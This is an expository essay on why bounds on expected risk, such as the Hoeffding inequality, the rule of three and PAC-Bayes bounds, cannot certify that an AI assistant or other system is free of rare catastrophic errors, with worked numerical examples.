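# Why bounds on expected risk cannot certify against rare catastrophic errors

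## What does a bound on expected risk promise?

In statistical learning theory, a generalization bound is an upper limit on a system's average error on new inputs, computed from its errors on a finite sample. Developers of machine-learning systems need such bounds because they can test a system on only some of the inputs it will meet. Someone who has to approve an aircraft component or an AI assistant often worries instead about a single error so harmful that no number of good outputs makes up for it. Whether a bound on the average can rule out such errors depends on exactly what it guarantees.

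### Loss, risk and the sample

An assistant that answers written requests will receive some requests often and others almost never. The input distribution gives the probability of each request. A loss function assigns each output a number, which is zero for a correct output and larger for worse ones. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which equals 1 for any error and 0 otherwise, but other loss functions can weight some errors more than others. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a fire alarm. A false alarm costs the owner 2,000 Danish kroner for the fire brigade, while a missed fire costs the owner a house worth 3,000,000 kroner.

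The expected risk R is the average loss over the whole input distribution. Nobody can compute it in practice, because nobody knows the distribution exactly. A tester can compute the empirical risk $\hat{R}$, the average loss over the n inputs in the sample:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)], \qquad \hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(X_i),Y_i)$$

Here f is the system, X an input, Y the correct output and ℓ the loss.

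"Risk" here is a statistical term. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aviation, rail and car industries, warns that it has no relation to risk in safety engineering. Aviation standards define risk as the combination of an event's probability and its severity, and call for both. Expected risk multiplies the two and adds up the results over all inputs to give a single number.

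The empirical risk is a guide to the expected risk only under two assumptions, which Seldin states at the start of his chapter on these bounds. The sample must consist of independent draws from one distribution, and later inputs must follow that same distribution. If a developer trains a language model on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applies it to Twitter, the second assumption fails, and the accuracy measured on newspaper text may be far from the accuracy on tweets. The standard bounds assume nothing else about the distribution, so statisticians call them distribution-free.

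### The general form

Delseny and colleagues give the typical shape of a generalization bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, for every setting w of the system's adjustable parameters,

$$R(f_w) \le \hat{R}(f_w) + \varepsilon(n, w, \delta)$$

The last term allows for a sample that is unrepresentative by chance. It shrinks as the sample gets larger and grows as the tester asks for more confidence (a smaller δ). It also has to account for how much freedom the developer had in fitting the system to the sample, which is why people call it a complexity term.

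An example from Seldin shows why that term is needed. Suppose a rule predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the sample contains at most n of them, and the developer may choose any assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers. Some assignment fits the sample perfectly, so the empirical risk is zero. The rule's predictions for the other students, who make up at least half, are no better than guesses, so its expected risk is at least 1/4.

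The main families of bounds differ in how they account for this freedom. PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, in their simplest form, cover a choice among K candidate systems fixed in advance and include ln K in the complexity term. VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) bounds allow infinitely many candidates and use the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a system picked at random from a distribution over candidates. Their complexity term includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between that distribution and one that the developer fixed before seeing the data.

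These margins can be large. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses a VC bound for linear classifiers, whose VC dimension is the number of input features plus one. With 1,000 features, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, its formula gives a margin of about 0.71. The bound therefore allows a classifier with no training errors to be wrong on about 71% of new inputs. According to Delseny and colleagues, most of the historical bounds for deep networks have margins too large at practical sample sizes to explain why the networks perform well.

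### A held-out test

A developer can avoid the complexity term by testing on inputs that were not used to build or choose the system. There is then only one candidate, fixed before the test. John Langford's 2005 tutorial, as restated in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021), calls the resulting limits test bounds because they can evaluate a finished classifier but don't help in learning one.

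The usual tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1. The proof takes a few steps. Suppose the test average falls short of R by at least ε. Then the n individual shortfalls, R minus the loss on each input, add up to at least nε, and for any positive number λ the exponential of λ times their sum is at least $e^{\lambda n \varepsilon}$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold, so it remains to limit the mean of that exponential. Because the draws are independent, the mean splits into a product of n separate means, and a lemma of Hoeffding's caps each of them at $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The choice λ = 4ε makes the result as small as possible:

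$$P(R - \hat{R} \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound in its usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The product step requires independent draws. Seldin points out that one can construct dependent draws whose average never converges to the true mean.

Suppose a developer tests an AI assistant on n = 100,000 requests, drawn at random from the kind that users send, and reviewers find no catastrophic answers. The assistant then handles N = 10 million requests a day in deployment, far fewer than the billions of daily queries that *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, considers.

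Let the loss be 1 for a catastrophic answer and 0 for any other. The expected risk R is then the failure probability p, the chance that a randomly drawn request gets a catastrophic answer. Suppose the test finds no catastrophic answers, so the empirical risk is zero. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, and the square-root term in the bound is 0.0039, so p is at most about 0.39%. At 10 million requests a day, the bound allows an average of up to about 39,000 catastrophic answers a day.

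Part of that figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality rather than from the test. The margin is the same whether the reviewers found no failures or 50,000, so it doesn't use the most informative part of the result. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which sets out statistical tests for how often a system gives ridiculous answers, describes the Hoeffding bound as extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, and uses a Chernoff bound instead. For losses that are only ever 0 or 1, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends an exact calculation from the binomial distribution as the most precise option. Either method would give a much lower upper bound in this example, though no distribution-free method can push it much below 1/n.

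The ceiling rises slowly as the tester demands more confidence, because δ enters the bound only through a logarithm under a square root. Reducing the chance of a wrong bound from one in twenty to one in a million raises the ceiling from 0.39% to 0.83%. Greater precision requires much more testing, since halving the margin takes four times as many requests.

The calculation also depends on the requests not having been used to choose the assistant. Suppose the developer had tested 1,000 versions on the same 100,000 requests and shipped one that had no failures. Some versions do well on a given sample by luck, and choosing the best performer tends to favor them. With K = 1,000, the margin becomes the square root of ln(K/δ)/(2n), and the ceiling rises to about 0.70%, or 70,000 failures a day. This is true even if the developer calls the data a test set, a point Seldin stresses because students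 find it hard. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* similarly warns that Hoeffding's formula, which it uses, does not automatically give a guarantee when the same sample is used to fit and score a classifier.

### Reading the guarantee clause by clause

The full statement about the assistant is that, with probability at least 95%, its average rate of catastrophic answers is at most 0.39% over requests drawn in the same way as the test requests. Readers can easily mistake this for a stronger guarantee.

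"With probability at least 95%" refers to the draw of the sample. The true rate p is fixed but unknown, while the test result depends on which sample was drawn. Seldin therefore recommends reading the inequality backwards: with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured loss does not understate the true loss by more than the margin. If a hundred developers each tested an assistant on a fresh sample, we would expect at most five to get an upper bound below the true rate, and they could not tell from their data that this had happened. The 95% is not the chance that this assistant is safe or that a day passes without a catastrophe.

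The 0.39% figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. The assistant may never fail catastrophically, or it may do so once in a million requests. At that rate, a test of 100,000 requests would usually show no failures, but we should expect ten a day in service. A clean test gives the same bound in both cases.

The average is over inputs. An assistant that gives a catastrophic answer to a random 0.39% of requests satisfies the statement, and so does one that always gives a catastrophic answer to one particular kind of request, provided that kind makes up no more than 0.39% of the traffic. The statement therefore gives no guarantee for any individual request. For a language model, the average is also over the randomness in its output, because the same request can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Angell and colleagues object that current safety evaluations concentrate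 on which inputs lead to harm and disregard this randomness.

The phrase "drawn in the same way as the test requests" limits the bound to the distribution that the test sampled. New users may make different requests from those in the test, and an attacker looking for weak spots certainly will. Delseny and colleagues expect performance in operation to be worse than performance on a dataset, because real life is more varied than the data. A bound computed from the old requests remains correct for the old distribution but doesn't apply to the new one.

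### Catastrophes, and three kinds of guarantee

People can weigh most errors against a system's benefits. A catastrophe, as the term is used here, is a failure so bad that it is unacceptable even once. Opinions differ on which failures qualify. A self-driving car that speeds through a residential street and hits a pedestrian could reasonably count. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment, sets a higher threshold. It defines catastrophic behavior as behavior that must never occur in the real world. It gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example and classes the car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic.

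The mathematics is the same on either definition. "Not even once" requires p times the number of requests to stay far below one, so for a single day of the assistant's service, p has to be far below one in 10 million. The Hoeffding ceiling is about 39,000 times that figure.

The example assumes that reviewers recognize every catastrophic answer they see. The Alignment Research Center makes a weaker assumption about an imaginary engineering assistant, whose proposals go through a "catastrophe detector" with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, but it says it does not currently know how to build such a detector. If the reviewers in the example miss some catastrophes, 0.39% is a ceiling only on the rate of catastrophes they would notice, and the true rate could be higher.

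Machine-learning developers typically train models to perform well on average. The Alignment Research Center observes that this can leave the probability of rare harmful events largely uncontrolled, so it helps to distinguish the different things a guarantee can cover.

An average-case guarantee limits the expected risk. For the assistant, it means that at most 0.39% of requests, on average, get a catastrophic answer. A tail-risk guarantee limits a high quantile of the loss, or the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR). For the assistant, it might mean that the harm averaged over the worst 1% of requests stays below a given level. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a stated set, however improbable. It might mean that no request of up to 1,000 words, in any language, gets a catastrophic answer from the assistant.

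## Why can a sample of n not reveal failures rarer than about 1 in n?

Hoeffding's inequality put the assistant's rate of catastrophic answers at no more than 0.39%. An exact calculation, which uses the fact that the test found no catastrophic answers, gives an upper bound of about 0.003%, roughly 130 times lower. No valid method can reliably get a lower bound from the test results alone, but a rate that low could still mean about 300 catastrophic answers a day.

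### The chance of a clean test

The example had n = 100,000 test requests and N = 10 million requests a day in service. Each test request gets a catastrophic answer with probability p and an acceptable one with probability 1 − p. Because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all n answers are acceptable is

$$P(\text{no failures in } n \text{ requests}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

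The approximation is good when p is small, so the chance of a clean test depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of failures. If p is 3/n, the tester has a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If p is 1/n, the chance is 36.8%, and if p is 0.1/n, it is 90.5%. A failure several times more common than 1 in n will therefore nearly always show up in the test, and one ten times rarer than 1 in n usually won't, though there is no sharp cutoff between them.

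An assistant that fails on one request in a million fails about ten times a day in service. It has a 90.5% chance of passing the test without a failure, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through its first day without one.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule of thumb that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε random trials. (Its appendix says that, for a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p trials is more than 50%, but the formula given there yields 13.5%.) The researchers ran into this limit with a simulated humanoid trained to stand, one version of which fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the formula above, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the 300,000 or so episodes that training took.

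### The rule of three

A tester doesn't know p and has to reason backwards from the clean result. Large values of p make a clean test very unlikely, so she can look for the value at which its probability drops to δ. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to δ and solving for p gives

$$p_{\max} = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

If the true p is higher than this, the probability of a clean test is below δ. A tester who reports this value after a clean test therefore understates the true rate with probability at most δ. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or 2.996, so the ceiling is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The simpler formula never gives a ceiling that is too low. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) derives it from the fact that (1 − p)^n is never larger than e^(−np).

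For the assistant, the ceiling is 3 in 100,000, or 300 catastrophic answers a day.

The rule is best known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). In the example, an old contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue visible on a scan) causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the 167 patients in a report on a new agent reacted. The rule of three puts a ceiling of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one. The report is also weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because if the two were equally risky,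 167 patients would still pass without a reaction 78% of the time. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the ceiling down to the old agent's risk.

Many people compute a confidence interval as the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations, with the standard deviation estimated from the same sample. This method conceals the problem when the sample contains no errors. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the interval has zero width, and the tester would conclude that p is exactly zero, whether she had checked 100,000 answers or ten. Langford trained decision trees on standard datasets and found this happening with trees that made no errors on the held-out examples. The method treats the error count as if it followed a bell curve, which is inaccurate near an error rate of zero.

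As with Hoeffding's bound, the confidence level affects the ceiling much less than n does. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the 3 in 3/n to 4.6. Allowing only a one-in-a-million chance that the ceiling is wrong changes it to 13.8, which gives the assistant a ceiling of about 1,380 failures a day. A tester who accepts a 50% chance of being wrong still gets a ceiling of 0.69/n, or 69 failures a day.

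The table gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures, the number of failures a day that this bound allows at 10 million requests a day, and the chance that the test misses a type of failure that occurs in one in a million requests.

| Clean test requests (n) | 95% ceiling on p | Failures a day permitted | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
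| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 | 90.5% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 | 36.8% |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 3 | 0.005% |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 0.3 | practically zero |

The third column is 3N/n. A clean test as large as a day's traffic is still consistent with three failures the next day, so the test has to be much larger than the deployment it is meant to cover. To hold the chance of any catastrophe to 5%, the tester would need about 600 million clean answers for one day of service and about 220 billion for a year.

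All of these figures assume n independent requests. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his framework and says that users of the theory have to judge it case by case. Suppose the 100,000 test requests came from 1,000 users, each of whom sent 100 versions of one question. If the assistant handles all versions of a question alike, the test contains only 1,000 independent trials, and the correct ceiling on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000.

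### Why no cleverer method does better

No statistical method can get more out of the same failure-free results, and the proof requires only two hypothetical systems.

Suppose system A never gives a catastrophic answer. System B gives the same answers as A, except on a set of requests with total probability p, where its answers are always catastrophic, so its failure probability is p. If both systems are tested on the same n requests, there is a probability of (1 − p)^n that none of the requests falls in that set. In that case, A and B produce identical results, and the tester must report the same upper bound on the failure probability for both, whatever method she uses.

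Suppose she uses a method that reports a ceiling below p whenever the test is clean. That ceiling is correct for A but wrong for B. If she tests B, the test is clean with probability (1 − p)^n, so the method is wrong at least that often. A valid method may be wrong with probability at most δ, so whenever (1 − p)^n is greater than δ, it must report at least p after a clean test.

With 100,000 requests and δ = 0.05, this applies to every p up to 3 in 100,000, which is the ceiling the rule of three gives, so the rule does as well as the proof allows. The rule is the zero-failure case of the exact binomial bound, which Langford describes as essentially perfectly tight. If a system's true error rate is not too close to zero, the bound is wrong in a share δ of samples, the most it is allowed.

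The proof allows a small exception, because a valid method can report a ceiling below p after some clean tests, as long as it does so rarely. For example, a tester could ignore the data, roll a twenty-sided die, and report a ceiling of zero if it lands on 20 and 100% otherwise. She would be wrong at most one time in twenty, so this is technically a valid 95% bound. For system B, a valid method can report a ceiling below p on at most a share δ/(1 − p)^n of clean tests, which is 5.5% when p is one in a million and n = 100,000.

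The argument applies regardless of how the developer built the system or how large it is. It also applies if the grading is more detailed. Reviewers could score every answer from 0 to 100 for how close it came to a catastrophe, but A and B would get the same scores outside the set because they give the same answers there. Near misses would help only if they were informative about the requests in the set, and that would be an assumption about the system. The proof doesn't rule out using other evidence to tell A and B apart, such as a network's weights.

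Sorting the requests into groups can even raise the ceiling. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because its pessimism builds up when an assessor combines several probabilities. Suppose the tester divides her 100,000 requests equally among ten topics, each with a tenth of the traffic, and applies the rule to each topic. Each topic gets a ceiling of 3 in 10,000, so the average is also 3 in 10,000. The ceiling on failures has risen from 300 a day to 3,000, although the data are the same.

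### Bounds that use the training data

The rule of three applies to one finished system and fresh data. If the developer used the same data to choose the system, the bound must also include the complexity term.

The simplest case is a choice among a finite set H of candidates, where the chosen one makes no errors on n examples. Take any candidate whose error rate is above ε. It gets through n examples without an error with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that at least one of them gets through is at most |H| times e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives the zero-error PAC bound:

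$$R \le \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With a single candidate, ln|H| is zero and the bound reduces to the rule of three. With the 1,000 versions of the assistant from the earlier example, ln|H| is 6.9, and the bound rises from 3 to 9.9 in 100,000, or about 990 failures a day. For neural networks, the term soon becomes too large for the bound to be useful. A network with only 10,000 parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^160,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 111,000, and with 100,000 examples the bound exceeds 100%.

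PAC-Bayes bounds have the divergence KL(Q‖P) in place of ln|H|. The developer fixes the distribution P in advance and draws the final system from Q. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, compare the main versions. One of the tightest is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat{R}(Q),\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}$$

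The lower-case kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one for the error rate on the sample and one for the true rate. If the sample contains no errors, the left-hand side is −ln(1 − R(Q)), and solving for the risk gives

$$R(Q) \le 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

Suppose training has moved Q away from P by a divergence of 10,000 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term in the numerator is 9.4, and the bound is about 9.5%. Under this bound, a network that made no errors on its training data could still fail on 950,000 requests a day. That figure is an average over systems drawn from Q, so a particular system could fail more often.

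Even with a divergence of zero, meaning the system has learned nothing from the data, this bound gives 9.4 in 100,000, about three times the rule of three. The excess comes from the 2√n inside the logarithm. Foong and colleagues found that no bound of this general type can be tighter on a given dataset than the formula without the 2√n. For a clean sample and a divergence of zero, that formula reduces to 1 − δ^(1/n), the exact ceiling from the held-out test. Any divergence above zero raises the bound. In their experiments on small artificial classification tasks with 30 to 60 data points, they tuned every part of the PAC-Bayes bounds for tightness, but the exact binomial bound on held-out data still gave better guarantees.

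### How many examples a learner needs

Learning theorists reached the same limit by asking how many examples an algorithm needs to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier with an error rate of at most ε, whatever the input distribution. This is easiest when the labels have no errors and the class contains a perfect classifier.

Two lower bounds date from 1989. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, credits the first to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth:

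$$n \ge \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is no higher than one in a million takes about 3 million examples without an error.

The second bound is due to Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. It brings in the VC dimension, V. If V is at least 2, ε at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100, any learning algorithm needs

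$$n \ge \frac{V-1}{32\,\varepsilon}$$

Their proof puts the possible errors on rare inputs. One common input has probability 1 − 8ε, and V − 1 rare inputs share the remaining 8ε equally. A sample of size (V − 1)/(32ε) contains rare inputs only (V − 1)/4 times on average, so it has a fair chance of leaving at least half of them unseen. The class contains a classifier for every possible labeling of these inputs, so the labels in the sample give no information about the unseen ones. Averaged over the possible labelings, any algorithm gets at least half of the unseen inputs wrong. When at least half of the rare inputs are unseen, its average error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 × 8ε = 2ε. Since the error can never exceed 8ε in this construction, it must then be above ε more than one time in seven. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues show that the chance of leaving so many inputs unseen is greater than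 7δ, so the algorithm's error exceeds ε with probability greater than δ.

For the linear classifiers with 1,000 features mentioned earlier, V is 1,001. By this bound, no algorithm trained on 100,000 examples can guarantee an error rate below about 0.03% for every distribution. At 10 million inputs a day, that rate means about 3,100 errors a day. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) later improved the coefficient by a factor of 8/3. The bound limits learning, though, and does not apply to a held-out test of a finished classifier.

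For decades, the known algorithms needed more examples than the lower bounds by a logarithmic factor. Hanneke closed the gap with an algorithm that trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. It needs a constant times (V + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which matches the two lower bounds combined. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) still gives this as the optimal rate. So even under the most favorable conditions, the error rate that the best possible learner can guarantee falls no faster than 1/n.

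### Estimating what the sample has missed

One statistical method does allow conclusions about things that never appeared in a sample. Suppose the tester sorts requests into kinds, such as questions about tax law or requests for a poem. The total probability of all the kinds that did not appear in the test is called the missing mass. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it during his wartime work on codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

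The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once, divided by n. The reason takes one line of algebra. A kind with probability q turns up exactly once in n draws with probability nq(1 − q)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once, and dividing by n leaves

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{kinds seen once}]}{n} = \sum_{\text{kinds}} q\,(1-q)^{n-1}$$

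Each term on the right is the probability of a kind multiplied by the chance that n − 1 draws miss it. The sum is therefore the expected missing mass after n − 1 requests, which is practically the same as after n for a large test.

If 2,000 kinds occurred exactly once among the 100,000 test requests, the estimate is 2%, so the tester should expect about 200,000 requests a day of kinds that the test never covered. This is useful information that the rule of three doesn't provide, but it only measures how unfamiliar the traffic will be. The assistant may handle all of those new kinds well, or it may fail on all of them. If the tester cautiously counted them all as possible catastrophes, her figure would be 2%, hundreds of times higher than the ceiling she already had.

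The estimate also depends on how finely she divides the requests. If she counts every distinct wording as its own kind, nearly every request occurs once and the estimate is close to 100%. If she uses a few broad topics, the estimate is close to zero, but a topic she has marked as covered may still contain a rare phrasing that triggers a failure.

The Good–Turing method is also subject to the 1-in-n limit, even in its own domain. Suppose the traffic consists of 50 common kinds and one rare kind with a probability of one in a million. In 90.5% of tests, the rare kind doesn't appear and no kind occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero.

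### Do real systems fail in arbitrary places?

A critic could reasonably say that the two-system proof is too pessimistic, because it shows only that a clean test can't rule out systems that nobody would build. System B behaves perfectly except on an arbitrary set of requests, whereas real networks tend to respond to similar inputs in similar ways. An assistant that fails on one request will probably fail on paraphrases of it, and it may come close to failing on many related requests.

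Some experimental evidence supports this view. Uesato and colleagues looked for failures of their simulated agents by relying on the observation that earlier versions of an agent fail more often than the final one, but in related ways. This worked well in the two settings they studied, though they say it would not be enough if the final agent's failures looked nothing like those of earlier versions.

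The critic is right that the proof doesn't make system B likely. It shows what a tester can guarantee without assumptions, and adding an assumption often lets her guarantee far more. Suppose she assumes that any failure of the assistant affects at least one request in 10,000. A test of 100,000 requests would miss such a failure with a probability of only 0.005%, so after a clean test she could state with more than 99.99% confidence that the assistant never fails catastrophically. Without the assumption, the same data gave a ceiling of 300 failures a day. But 100,000 requests are too few to check the assumption that rarer failures don't exist.

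Winkler and colleagues show the same effect with less drastic assumptions. Their Bayesian analysis starts with a prior (a probability distribution for p that expresses what they believe before seeing the data) and updates it. For the new contrast agent, they choose a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the known risk of the old agent, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the updated distribution gives a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%. The rule of three gave 1.8% from the same patients, about sixteen times as much. A tester can't avoid choosing by picking a prior that is supposed to express no opinion, because a uniform prior gives almost exactly the same ceiling as the rule of three, while other supposedly neutral priors give ceilings arbitrarily close to zero.

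Winkler and colleagues consider this a reason to choose the prior carefully and state it openly. They also warn against treating the rule-of-three ceiling as an estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the supposedly cautious ceiling of 3 in 13,000 as the false-positive rate understated the chance that she had the disorder, giving about 2% rather than the 5% or so that came from an estimate of that rate based on what doctors knew about the test.

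Their advice makes sense when someone has to decide on the available evidence. It is harder to justify a certificate that a catastrophe will not happen in this way, because the data change the answer so little. Suppose a regulator thinks before the test that there is a 10% chance that the assistant is like system B, which fails once in a million requests, and a 90% chance that it is like system A. System A is certain to complete a test of 100,000 requests without a failure, and system B has a 90.5% chance of doing so. If the assistant completes the test without a failure, Bayes' rule reduces her 10% to 9.1%. Reducing it to 1% would take about 2.4 million requests without a failure.

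## What does a low average say about where and how badly a system fails?

The ceilings in the last section limit how often the assistant gives a catastrophic answer, and they count every such answer as a loss of 1. Many evaluations use the zero-one loss, which counts every error as 1, however bad it is. An assistant that misspells a word in one answer out of 1,000 then has an expected risk of 0.1%, the same as one that recommends a lethal dose of a medicine equally often. A tester can distinguish the two assistants by giving worse errors larger losses, but the sample she needs then grows with the largest loss.

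### Weighting failures by severity

Suppose she gives a typing error a loss of 1 and a catastrophic answer a loss of M = 1 million. If all n test answers are free of errors of any kind, the rule of three limits the share of answers with an error to about ln(1/δ)/n. No error costs more than M, so

$$R \le \frac{M\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With 100,000 clean answers and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 30. The tester can guarantee only that the assistant's expected harm is no worse than thirty typing errors per answer, although she has seen none. Lowering that bound to one typing error in every ten answers would take 30 million clean answers. By the two-system argument, a better formula would not solve this. A system that causes a loss of M on a set of requests with probability p has an expected loss of pM, and it passes the test as often as it did when each failure counted as 1.

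Uesato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving car company that believes one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. If the car crashes more often than once in 100 million miles, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile, it does more harm than good, and the company should not deploy it. They conclude that the company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles. Even that is too few for 95% confidence, because a car that crashes at exactly the limiting rate has a 37% chance of covering the distance without an accident. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 million accident-free miles. If it considered a crash ten times worse, it would need about 3 billion.

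Hoeffding's inequality gives a much worse result. It applies to losses between 0 and 1, so the tester has to divide every loss by M before using it and multiply the margin by M afterwards. For a fixed margin ε, the sample size becomes

$$n \ge \frac{M^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Uesato and colleagues use this formula to calculate that the car needs 10¹⁶ times as many one-mile trips as it would if a crash caused no more loss than an ordinary mile can. Most of that figure comes from the inequality, which ignores how rare crashes are. Under any method, the number of trips needed still grows at least in proportion to M.

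All of these calculations require a value for M, the largest possible loss. For the owner of the fire alarm in Seldin's textbook, M is 3,000,000 kroner, the value of the house she would lose if the alarm missed a fire. If the alarm works for 1,000 nights without an error, the bound on the expected loss is about 9,000 kroner a night, as much as four or five false alarms cost. A bound of 10 kroner a night would take 900,000 nights without an error, or about 2,500 years. M is harder to set for an AI system whose failures might include the Alignment Research Center's example, the destruction of all life on Earth.

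### Losses with no known limit

If the tester can't name a largest loss, a sample gives her no upper bound on the average at all. The statisticians Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved a general result of this kind in 1956. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024), a paper on checking probabilistic systems by simulation, gives a short construction for quantities that, like losses, can't be negative. Take any system and add an event with a tiny probability τ and a loss of v/τ. The event alone contributes

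$$\tau \cdot \frac{v}{\tau} = v$$

to the average, so the expected loss is at least v. The developer can make τ so small that the event will almost certainly not occur in the sample, and v can still be as large as we like.

Let U be the upper bound that the tester computes from her n results. If her method is valid at 95% confidence for every system, U must be at least v in at least 95% of tests of the altered system. The original and altered systems produce the same sample unless the added event occurs, which has probability at most nτ. So in tests of the original system, U must be at least v with probability at least 95% minus nτ. This holds for arbitrarily small τ and arbitrarily large v, so U must be infinite in at least 95% of tests of the original system, even if that system never makes a mistake.

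The limitation applies only to upper bounds. If a sample contains many large losses, the tester can show that the average is high, but she can't use small losses to show that it is low. The result still constrains current research. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) assumes only that the data can't be negative, and notes that the classical bounds of Hoeffding and Bernstein require stronger assumptions.

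There are two usual ways to avoid this problem. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) assumes that every value lies in a known, bounded interval. *Can we have it all?* (2025) instead restricts the moments of the distribution, which are averages of powers of the quantity, such as its variance. A tester who wants a number needs a specific upper limit on the variance. Assuming only that the variance is finite isn't enough, because the altered system above also has a finite variance.

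She could also cap the losses by recording anything worse than 1,000 typing errors as exactly 1,000. Her bound would then be finite and valid, but only for the capped loss. A catastrophe a million times worse than a typing error would be recorded at a thousandth of its real harm.

### Robust estimates of the mean

*Better scalability under potentially heavy-tailed feedback* (Holland, 2020) describes two ways to estimate a mean that work better than the plain average when data contain occasional extreme values. The median-of-means method splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Olivier Catoni's estimator solves an equation that limits how much any single loss can shift the result.

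Both methods are much more reliable than the plain average at high confidence. If the tester knows only that the variance is finite, the guaranteed bound on the error grows like 1/√δ for the plain average and like √(ln(1/δ)) for the robust methods, where δ is the allowed chance of being wrong. When δ is one in a million, the first factor is 1,000 and the second is 3.7. But the bounds are also proportional to the standard deviation σ of the losses, and a rare catastrophe can account for nearly all of σ without appearing in the sample.

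Suppose one answer in ten contains a typing error, with a loss of 1, and one in a million is catastrophic, with a loss of 1 million. Typing errors contribute 0.1 to the average loss and catastrophes contribute 1, so the true average is 1.1. Typing errors contribute 0.09 to the variance and catastrophes contribute about 1 million, so the standard deviation σ is about 1,000.

A test of 100,000 answers has a 90.5% chance of containing no catastrophe. If it contains none, the tester finds an average of about 0.1 and a sample standard deviation of about 0.3. The textbook 95% interval, which uses the sample standard deviation, runs from about 0.098 to 0.102, but the true average is about eleven times the upper end. She could not detect this from the data, because the sample variance measures only the spread of the losses that occurred.

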